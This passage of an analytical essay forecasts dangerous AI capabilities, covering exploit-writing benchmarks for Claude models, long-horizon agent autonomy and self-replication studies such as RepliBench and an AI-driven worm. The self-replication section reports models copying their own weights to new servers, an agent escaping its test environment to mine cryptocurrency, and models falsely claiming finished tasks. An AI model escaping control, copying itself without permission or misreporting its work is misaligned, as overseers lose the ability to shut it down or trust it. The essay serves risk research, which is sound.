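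The table adds two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 repaired flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine and records how many of 16 intermediate abilities it demonstrates on the way to a complete exploit. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can carry out an operation whose many stages depend on one another on a simulated network. The last column shows Opus 5's score on a scale where Opus 4.8's score is 0% and Mythos 5's is 100%.

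| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed by Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, any flaw found | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| Firefox 147, at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| ExploitBench, average abilities out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
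| CyScenarioBench, challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits on about 830 targets | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Opus 5 had almost caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but was well behind at turning them into complete exploits. The 31% in the bottom row comes from a small sample, so the true share could easily be higher or lower. The Firefox result, which comes from 250 attempts by each model, shows the same pattern.

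The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. It ran an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks with planted weaknesses. On one network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts, comparable to Mythos 5. On another, which had basic defences and which no model had yet beaten, its best attempt got one step further than any earlier model's, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. The institute judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended business networks once they had access. Much of that work involves taking advantage of outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so it depends less on writing difficult exploits.

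Comparing Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 may be more informative than comparing it with Mythos 5, because Anthropic avoided cyber training for both Opus models and charges the same price for them. The number of complete Firefox exploits rose from 22 out of 250 with Opus 4.8 to 131 out of 250 with Opus 5. So a lot of skill at exploitation can also come as a by-product, although avoiding deliberate training may leave a model behind the leaders.

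Opus 5 also came close to Mythos Preview, the model that had caused the alarm in April. In Anthropic's later run of the Firefox test, Mythos Preview produced complete exploits in 70.8% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 abilities and Opus 5 averaged 10.14, though Anthropic used three attempts per flaw for Mythos Preview and five for Opus 5. If avoiding cyber training delayed the skill, the delay was more than three and a half months on the Firefox test and perhaps less on ExploitBench.

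The "avoiding" in Anthropic's statement is also limited, because it applies only to the tasks Anthropic chose to train on. Pre-training still includes a great deal of text about computer security, since people publish so much of it. Only Anthropic knows where it drew the line between a cyber task and an ordinary coding task.

### Model size as another explanation

Mythos 5 is probably larger than Opus 5 and trained differently. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. *Behold Mythos!*, from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, gives Fable 5's price as $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sends and $50 per million that the model writes. Opus 5 costs half as much, at $5 and $25. Companies don't set prices by size alone, but larger models cost more to run. Anthropic has not disclosed Mythos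 5's size or training methods.

A larger model might write better exploits than a smaller one even if neither had any cyber training. It could remember more obscure technical detail, for example, or lose track less often during a long attempt. On ExploitGym, another test of exploitation, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when each attempt could last two hours. Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 5* that it fell further behind when attempts could last six hours. He thinks that avoiding cyber training explains part of the difference in hacking skill, so size could explain the rest.

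However, Mythos 5's size doesn't seem to have given it a general advantage. On Anthropic's combined index, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. If Mythos 5 exploited flaws better simply because it was more capable overall, we would expect it to score higher on the index too. Its lead is therefore fairly specific to hacking, or at least to skills the index doesn't measure well.

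Differences in training could explain such a gap, but outsiders don't know whether Mythos 5 had any deliberate cyber training. Carlini and colleagues denied such training, but they were writing about Mythos Preview. If Mythos 5 had none either, size or some other difference must explain the whole gap. The existing comparison changes at least two things at once. To separate the causes, Anthropic could train two copies of the same pre-trained model identically, except that one also practises hacking, and compare the results.

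### An attempt to reduce the skill

Anthropic tried to limit hacking skill in Opus 4.7, which came out about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It reported that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning that it wanted the model to improve at ordinary work without improving as much at hacking.

The system card results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* were mixed. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a description, Opus 4.7 scored 73%, compared with 74% for Opus 4.6. On the Firefox test, it completed exploits in 1.2% of attempts, up from 0.8%, a difference of one exploit in 250 attempts. But its partial success rate roughly doubled, from 22.8% to 45.2%. When Anthropic later repeated the test, its partial success rate was 35.2%, still well above the original result for Opus 4.6.

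The effort may have worked to some extent. Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, so one might have expected its CyberGym score to rise, and the next model, Opus 4.8, did score higher, at 78.8%. But on OSS-Fuzz, Opus 4.7 produced three results more serious than any from Opus 4.8. There is no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the effort, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much difference it made.

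The complete-exploit rates on the Firefox test put this in perspective. All four models have had the same price since Opus 4.6.

| Model | Anthropic's approach to cyber skill in training | Complete Firefox exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | None stated | 0.8% |
| Opus 4.7 | Tried to reduce it | 1.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | Avoided cyber tasks | 8.8% |
| Opus 5 | Avoided cyber tasks | 52.4% |

Whatever Anthropic did to Opus 4.7, the skill had grown more than fortyfold two models later.

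Removing the skill altogether would probably make the models worse products, because a good programmer needs to see when code will fail on unusual input. Anthropic has had more success blocking requests. With its default safeguards on, neither Opus 4.7 nor Opus 4.8 scored any points on the Firefox test, and their CyberGym scores fell to 7.1% and 1.0%. For Opus 5, Anthropic largely reused the safeguards of Fable 5, but relaxed them so that any customer could search source code for flaws, which is a normal part of writing secure software. It still blocked searches for flaws in finished programs whose source code isn't available, which attackers more often need.

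### Why skills travel together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency with a general factor. Language models show a similar pattern. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compared dozens of public models on standard benchmarks. One general factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in their scores. Two more factors, which mainly reflected mathematical reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

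Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a related idea to place models and benchmarks on one scale. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D, and a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer chooses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the published scores together.

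In an invented example, a coding benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a hacking benchmark has one of 158, both with a = 0.2.

| Model's capability | Coding score | Hacking score |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 27% | 7% |
| 150 | 50% | 17% |
| 160 | 88% | 60% |

A developer that raised its model's capability from 145 to 160 to sell better coding would also raise the hacking score from 7% to 60%. If the formula fitted perfectly, a forecaster could predict the hacking score from the model's general capability and the difficulty of the hacking test, without studying demand for hacking.

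The formula never fits perfectly, and the result depends on the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic's version of the index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, and Anthropic says that selecting them is the index's greatest source of uncertainty. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so they couldn't measure its capability precisely.

It is also unclear why one factor explains so much. Some skills overlap, as when finding a security flaw and repairing an ordinary bug both require a model to work out what a program does, guess where it might go wrong and run it to check. Larger models and more computing power also tend to improve many skills at once. But scores could rise together even if no skill helped any other, because developers train their models for many benchmarks. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI raised this problem in 2025 after examining the index for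 patterns that general capability did not explain. The clearest was that Claude models did better on tasks that involved using tools, and worse on vision and mathematics, than their general capability predicted. That looks like the result of Anthropic's priorities.

A correlation between coding and hacking scores therefore can't show that coding practice produces hacking skill. Better evidence comes from leaving one skill out of training and seeing what happens, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Opus 5. Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 in both general capability and finding flaws. Its ability to complete exploits improved a great deal but did not keep pace with its general capability.

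### What comes free and what has to be trained

Models appear to learn to find flaws in source code as a by-product of learning to code well. The skill uses the same abilities as debugging, models had it before Mythos Preview, and avoiding cyber training barely reduced it in Opus 5. It is also cheap to use. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. They found several dozen problems, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

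Better coding also brings some skill at writing exploits, but later. Programmers rarely write exploits, so ordinary coding exercises probably cover less of what the task requires. In work with Mozilla before Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that writing an exploit cost about ten times as much as finding a flaw. A model may need to be considerably better at coding before its exploits work, but the success rate can then climb quickly.

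Completing exploits reliably and coordinating a long operation are the hacking skills most likely to need deliberate training. Opus 5 fell furthest behind Mythos 5 on these skills, and Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5.1, also substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. This evidence is not strong, because a larger model might close the gap without special training.

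Even if that last part needs training, the training would probably not be expensive. Adding a narrow office skill costs about $2 million at the prices Barber and Denain collected. Hacking exercises might cost several times more because experts would have to write them, but scoring them would be cheap, and a single defence contract could cover the total.

Forecasters should therefore expect models to get better at finding flaws as they get better at coding, which businesses already pay for, and should give little weight to how many customers ask for flaw-finding itself. Demand matters more for reliable exploitation, because a developer may have to train for it deliberately. But the Opus models suggest that even without that training, a developer's models will gain much of the skill within months if their coding keeps improving.

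## Long-horizon autonomy

Long-horizon autonomy is the ability to work towards a goal through many steps without a person approving each one. Many businesses that pay for coding help want it because they would rather hand over a whole job and come back when it is finished. It counts as a dangerous capability because serious harm usually takes many steps. A criminal whose AI agent could run a long attack alone would not have to recruit skilled hackers, and a system acting against its operators' wishes could get further before anyone noticed. Probably no other dangerous capability has so many customers, so it is a good test of how much sooner demand can make a capability arrive.

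### The case for agents over tools

In 2011 Karnofsky suggested that powerful AI could work like Google Maps, which ranks possible routes and leaves the driving to the user. He called this kind of AI a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would work out the best action and then take it. Software can usually work out an action without taking it, so Karnofsky expected developers to be able to build tools instead of agents.

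Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition would push tool AIs towards becoming agents, mainly because people are slow. Suppose a job has 100 steps, each of which takes the AI 5 seconds to do and a human supervisor 20 seconds to approve. The job takes about 42 minutes with approval and 8 minutes without. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the unsupervised job takes 50 seconds, but the supervised one still takes 34 minutes. As the AI gets faster, removing the supervisor saves the customer a larger share of the job's time.

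Supervisors can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players were increasingly losing because of their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can decide which data to examine, or how long to think about a question, learns more from the same amount of computing. And an agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. That last step is weaker as a prediction about customers, because they pay for what a system will do, and an agent that could have stopped at advice might still delete a database. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow adoption, but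 thinks the pressure to adopt agents will remain because "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want".

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reached a similar conclusion in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith was concerned with capable systems that make and carry out plans and understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. He argued that planning is useful because many valuable jobs consist of choosing steps towards a goal and changing them when something goes wrong. He added that the most efficient training methods may happen to produce planners, or that planning may emerge in any sufficiently sophisticated system, whether or not its developer wants it. Assuming such systems become possible and affordable, Carlsmith estimated an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to build them.

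If planning does emerge by itself, autonomy is partly a by-product capability and does not depend on demand. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also argues that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. It adds that companies are trying to build agents because their users want them.

### Reliability and control

Customers may want an agent to do a job but still want control over it. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published by Asterisk, Cotra and Narayanan discussed why some agents were useful and others weren't. Narayanan thought much of the difference came from how much damage mistakes do. An agent that writes a research report can be wrong without doing much damage, because the user can ignore the report. A shopping agent that makes a mistake has already spent the user's money. He therefore wanted researchers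 to measure reliability separately from capability.

A simple formula shows when delegation is worthwhile. Suppose a job takes a person H hours at a wage of w. An agent's attempt costs a, and checking it takes c hours. With probability p the work passes the check, and otherwise the person does the job as before. There is also a probability e that the agent makes a mistake nobody catches, at a cost of L. Delegating saves money when

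p × w × H > a + w × c + e × L.

An agent might succeed half the time at a job that takes a person five hours at $100 an hour. Using it saves $250 of labor on average and costs $120 ($20 for the run and $100 for an hour of checking), so the customer saves $130 on average. If there is also a 2% chance of an unnoticed mistake that costs $10,000, the expected cost rises to $320, and the customer would do better not to use the agent, even though its capability is the same in both cases.

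High-frequency trading offers evidence of demand for both autonomy and control. Firms that trade in fractions of a second can't wait for human approval, so they let software act alone. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, one such firm, sent large numbers of unintended orders and lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Trading firms kept using autonomous software, but with limits on what it may buy and how much. Customers who want control may therefore be satisfied with restricted permissions, which take much less time than approving every step.

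Cotra asked Narayanan whether he would change his mind if a small team built an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding, but too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said this would be very convincing, because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. But he had seen no evidence that developers could make agents reliable just by using more computing power.

### Auto-GPT

People tried to build such agents well before the models were ready. In June 2020, soon after OpenAI opened access to GPT-3, someone connected it to a command line and tried to make it act alone. The clearest test came on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after the release of GPT-4, when a game developer named Toran Bruce Richards published a free program called Auto-GPT. The user typed in a goal, such as researching a market and writing a report. The program prompted GPT-4 to choose an action, carried it out, returned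 the result, and repeated this until the model marked the goal complete.

Within weeks, more than 100,000 people had starred Auto-GPT on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Starring is free, so the stars were a sign of curiosity more than willingness to pay. But users had to pay OpenAI for every step. GPT-4 cost 3 cents per thousand tokens it read and 6 cents per thousand it wrote. A step that read 6,000 tokens and wrote 1,000 cost 24 cents, so a run of 50 such steps cost $12.

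Most of these runs achieved little. Auto-GPT often repeated the same search, forgot what it had finished or built a plan on an invented fact. METR later estimated GPT-4's time horizon at about five minutes, so the model usually failed at jobs long enough to be worth delegating.

Investors put $12 million into Auto-GPT's company that October, but money could not fix the model quickly. In February 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Code, one of the first coding agents that many programmers trusted with real work. By then the best time horizon had grown from about 5 minutes to about 50. That is 3.3 doublings in 23 months, or one every seven months, which matches METR's average for 2019 to 2025. The excitement of 2023 therefore doesn't seem to have sped up progress in the first two years.

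### METR's time horizons, 2019 to 2026

In one of METR's longer tasks, described by the newsletter Understanding AI, the model must speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing code that runs on graphics chips. The task takes a human programmer about eight hours. The table gives METR's estimates for some of the leading models of their time.

| Model | Released | Human time of tasks it completes half the time |
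|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Best public models | By November 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on new tasks |

METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. A forum post about the revision, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, put the new growth rate at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. In November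 2026 Kinniment and colleagues again found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

The last two rows of the table can't be compared to measure the rate of growth, because the 27-hour figure comes from a harder set of tasks than the figure for Opus 4.6. The comparison would suggest slower growth, with horizons only slightly more than doubling in nine months.

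Demand may have contributed to the faster pace. Once coding agents had paying customers, developers had good reason to train models on long tasks, and they did. But reinforcement learning on language models also became much more effective in 2024, so the timing fits both explanations. Without that advance, the same spending would probably have produced less progress.

If the recent rate continued, models' time horizon would grow from 27 hours to a month of full-time work (about 160 hours) in nine months, around August 2027. At the older rate, this would take 18 months. Both dates depend on horizon estimates, which can be imprecise. METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the imprecision came partly from a shortage of long tasks, since most of the original ones took people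 eight hours or less.

The human completion times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for tasks that few people had attempted or that nobody had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate, although it could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks attracted better programmers.

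A horizon also doesn't measure how long a job the model could take over from an experienced employee. METR compares models with people who are new to a project, such as contractors, and someone who knows the code might finish a 27-hour task in a fraction of the time. Most managers also wouldn't delegate a job that the model fails half the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR found GPT-5 could complete 80% of tasks only if they took people about 25 minutes or less. The original paper reports a similar gap, with 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. It also reports much lower success on "messier" tasks.

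### Longer tasks and messier work

By November 2026 several organisations had tested agents on work that is hard to score automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers, and the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best models have still gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task in a year. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index.

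OpenAI has published results for real jobs that its researchers delegate to agents. The agents completed 46% of the jobs that would take a person two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Performance varied widely by type of work, and the agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). In September OpenAI had announced that it had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That announcement is consistent with the 46% completion rate, because a system can finish some tasks that take days and still fail about half of those that take a few hours.

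A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests that the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own work is around two hours, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The gap looks even larger at 80% success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. Its figures imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the extrapolated horizon for the best model was 26.7 hours.

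That comparison exaggerates the difference because the extrapolated horizons are for the best model from any company, while the internal ones are for models that OpenAI and Google were using. When Naam matches the models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times the internal ones instead of 133 and 177 times. Some delegated tasks may also be impossible. If one task in ten can't be done with the information provided, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it may only manage that on very short tasks. METR removes impossible tasks from its tests, but employers may still assign them. The internal figures may therefore underestimate what the models can do, but they probably give a better idea of how much work a company could delegate to them.

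### What people let agents do

Tests don't measure how much autonomy people give an agent capable of it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's models, from Claude Code and from outside developers who build their own products on Claude. In Claude Code, Anthropic could measure how long each turn lasted, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

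The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

These runs grew steadily longer. If only the models' ability had limited them, one would expect their length to jump whenever Anthropic released a better model. The steady growth suggests that users were gradually learning to trust a tool that could already have done more. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy a model can handle and the autonomy its users give it.

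Changes in individual users' habits fit this explanation. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving every action and started watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong, much as trading firms do.

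Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period. This is weaker evidence of an overhang because Anthropic released better models during those months, so staff may have had less to correct.

Some short turns have little to do with trust. When Claude stopped on its own, 35% of the time it did so to offer the user a choice of approaches, and 12% of the time to ask for a password or other access, which a more capable model would also need. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday to more tightly defined work, so the rise in autonomy was less smooth than it appears from the autumn figures.

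Comparing the 45-minute runs with Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours does not measure the overhang, because the 45 minutes is the time the model spent, while METR's figure is the time a person would need. If an agent works ten times as fast as a person, it does in 45 minutes what would take a person seven and a half hours, which is longer than the horizon. On that assumption, the most ambitious users had no overhang. A better measure would estimate how long a person would have taken over each delegated task, then compare that with the longest task the model does reliably enough for the user's purposes. OpenAI's data on delegated tasks come closest to this, but they cover only one company.

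The case for an overhang looks stronger for most users, since the median turn contains less than eight minutes of human work even if the model works ten times as fast as a person. But many requests are small because the user doesn't need more.

### Newer usage data

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) added data through April from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people. A typical session had four turns, and each instruction set off about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

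Users were also delegating more valuable work. Anthropic estimated what each task would have cost on a freelance marketplace and found that the average rose 27% between October and April. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the combined share for writing and data analysis doubled to about 20%.

People who knew their subject got much more work out of each instruction. A novice's instruction produced about five actions and 600 words, while an expert's produced about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Novices had a verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users whom Anthropic rated intermediate or better. The user's ability to describe and check the work can therefore limit delegation, and neither a better model nor more trust from the user would entirely remove that limit.

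The June study leaves out sessions that run without a person present, although Anthropic says these make up a substantial share of use. These sessions are probably the most autonomous, so both studies may understate how much people delegate. Companies are building for this kind of work. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists features of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that let agents run in the background, start on a schedule or take jobs from a queue, with a person stepping in only when something fails. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers used coding agents throughout the day, often several at once.

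People delegate much less to AI agents outside software. In Anthropic's February data, programming accounted for nearly half of the actions taken by third-party developers' agents, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but checking a contract or a diagnosis may take nearly as long as producing it.

### What a long run costs

Agents have been cheap compared with people for some time. In METR's original paper, more than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have earned for the same work. Anthropic's searches of OpenBSD for security flaws cost less than $20 each, enough for only a few minutes of a skilled consultant's time.

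For a five-hour job at $100 an hour, an agent that costs a tenth of the wage costs $50 to run, while an hour of checking costs $100. Cheap runs also let customers try several times. On tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, four tries would raise the chance of at least one success from about 50% to 65%. If attempts were independent, it would rise to 94%, but GPT-5 was inconsistent on only about a third of these tasks, and repeating the attempt doesn't help with the rest. This supports Narayanan's doubt that developers could make agents reliable with more computing alone, although better models have since improved reliability a good deal.

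Coding agents can cost more than the people they assist when used very heavily. Top researchers at OpenAI spend up to $23,000 a day on them, Udinmwen reports. A researcher paid for at $1 million a year costs about $4,000 per working day, so the agents can cost nearly six times as much. OpenAI wouldn't allow this unless it thought the extra research was worth the money, which is another sign of strong own-use demand. Most businesses can't earn that much from faster work, so cost may limit how many agents they run at once, even if each run is a bargain.

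### Feasibility or willingness to delegate

Technical feasibility clearly limited long-horizon autonomy from 2020 to 2023. People wanted agents enough to build them from models that could manage only a few minutes of work. Many Auto-GPT users already gave it complete freedom, so trusting it more would have made no difference.

Feasibility probably remained the main limit until mid-2025, although better models were making it worthwhile for programmers to delegate work. Even in August, GPT-5 reached 80% success only on tasks of about 25 minutes, and checking the result could use up much of the time saved.

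Between late 2025 and early 2026, users' willingness to delegate became a real limit on how long agents worked on their own on software that tests can check. The longest runs grew even between model releases, and users gave Claude more freedom as they gained experience. Since then, models have improved faster than users' habits seem to have changed, so the gap between what models can do and what users delegate to them has probably widened. For messy work, the limit is still mostly what agents can do. OpenAI's researchers are willing to delegate, but their agents still fail about half of the jobs that take two to four hours.

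Throughout these years, demand was strong enough that developers built longer-running agents about as soon as they knew how, so studying customers more closely would not have helped a forecaster predict the dates. Extrapolating METR's trend would have worked fairly well for coding tasks, though the predicted dates would have been too late for coding after 2024 and too early for ordinary office work.

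Customers' caution gives less protection against misuse. In the delegation formula, a company has to count the damage its agent might do, but a criminal can ignore damage to others. As Cotra pointed out to Narayanan, regulation and people's preferences won't hold back harmful uses the way they hold back helpful ones. A criminal might therefore give an agent full autonomy while most businesses are still approving their agents' actions one by one.

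## Self-replication

Many businesses want AI agents that can finish long jobs alone, but hardly anyone wants to buy one that copies itself without permission. Self-replication means that a model obtains computing resources, sets up a working copy of itself on them and keeps the copy running. This differs from a company starting 1,000 extra copies of a model to serve more customers, since the company chose to make those copies, pays for the computers and can switch them off.

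A model that has copied itself onto other people's computers may be impossible to switch off. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that a catastrophically dangerous self-replicating system could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down, though it accepts that some self-replicating systems might spread widely and do little harm.

An agent can go from authorised to unauthorised copying while doing ordinary work. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gave agents routine cloud jobs, such as distributing users' requests among servers, which they could do by starting more copies of a model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added a test in which an automatic process kept shutting copies down to free up computers. If a company lets an agent run up to 20 copies, starting a 21st is unauthorised, but it takes the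 same skills as starting the 20th, which is routine maintenance.

### Who pays for each part

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues. *RepliBench* divides self-replication into four parts, each of which has a lawful version that somebody will pay for.

| Part | Lawful version | Who pays for it | Version with almost no lawful customer |
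|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining money and computers | Opening cloud accounts, making payments | Users of shopping, finance and office agents | Passing identity checks with false documents |
| Obtaining the model's weights | Backing up files, downloading free models | Businesses that run their own models | Taking weights that a company protects |
| Installing the copy | Setting up software on new servers | Almost any business with servers | Using somebody else's computer |
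| Keeping it running | Restarting a service after a fault | Banks, hospitals, online shops | Resisting removal by the owner |

Lawful tasks require most of the skill needed for self-replication. A business that wants to run a free model on its own servers would pay for an agent that could install the model and fix whatever went wrong. The same agent could probably install the model on a computer it had no right to use, if it could get access.

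Companies and programmers are already building tools that let AI agents handle money. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* classified more than 1,000 public tools that connect agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents transfer assets or place trades instead of only reading data. The report didn't check whether the tools worked as advertised, so this is better evidence of what people want to build than of what agents can do.

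A forecaster who treated self-replication as a separate product would expect it to arrive late. If it cost $1 billion to develop and lawful buyers would pay only $100,000, the cost would have to fall 10,000-fold, which would take about 8.4 years if it fell threefold each year. But if self-replication is mostly a by-product of cloud administration, coding and longer-running agents, the size of its own market has little effect on when it arrives.

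### RepliBench

RepliBench contains 86 tasks in 20 families. In one family, the model has to sign up for a cloud account, and in another it has to make a copy of itself that can make further copies. AISI ran the tests in closed environments and used simulated banks and cloud companies where it could.

Black and colleagues tested five leading models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts for 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest version of each task, it met this standard in nine. The standard is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time meets it if its attempts are independent. Outside a test, a failed attempt might also alert somebody.

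According to AISI's *RepliBench* announcement, the models did best on tasks with a well-defined interface, such as renting a suitable computer or sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But every model failed the identity check, so they could not have used most ordinary banking without human help. They also struggled to get past realistic protections on model weights and to set up copies that kept working.

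The scores could understate what the models were able to do, because some of the failures may have had little to do with skill. Models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, or refused to continue once they noticed that the environment was simulated.

AISI designed RepliBench mainly to rule out self-replication. A model that can't do the separate tasks involved probably can't replicate itself, but a high score doesn't show that it can.

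### Later results from the institute

AISI has since reported success rates on 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 scored below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models scored above 60%. Hardly anybody was trying to buy self-replication during those years, so most of the improvement probably came from training for other purposes.

In the third quarter of 2025, the leading models were best at obtaining computers and money, and worst at installing copies and keeping access to the computers. Demand doesn't explain this order very well, since businesses have paid for reliable software installation for decades. The harder tasks may involve more steps and more chances for something to break, which is also why agents fail at other long jobs. In that case, self-replication should improve as agents become able to work for longer, which customers are paying for.

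The tasks are still simpler than real self-replication, which would require a model to complete several stages in a row without anyone noticing. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models still couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

There is also little evidence that models try to replicate without being asked, and AISI had found none. But in one laboratory study described in the international report, researchers presented a model with code and weights as its own, and it copied them to new servers when it had the chance. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions an experimental agent, built by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, that got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. That agent was obtaining resources but not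 copying itself.

### Tests of the whole sequence

By 2025 researchers had seen models make working copies of themselves, but not break into another computer to do so. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that models had copied themselves between deliberately insecure computers in the laboratory when instructed to.

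A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) described a worm (a program that spreads between computers by itself) that relied on a model small enough to run on a single graphics chip. The researchers released it only inside an isolated network. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, gives its success rates as about 80% for finding a weakness, 53% for using it and 88% for setting up the copy, or about 37% for the whole sequence. The 88% figure overstates the model's ability, because the researchers had supplied tools that did some of the copying work.

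The worm had a 37% success rate, but its copies could keep trying. Five independent attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success, though an attack that fails on a computer once will often fail there again. The researchers still found that having many copies made the worm resilient even though each copy often failed.

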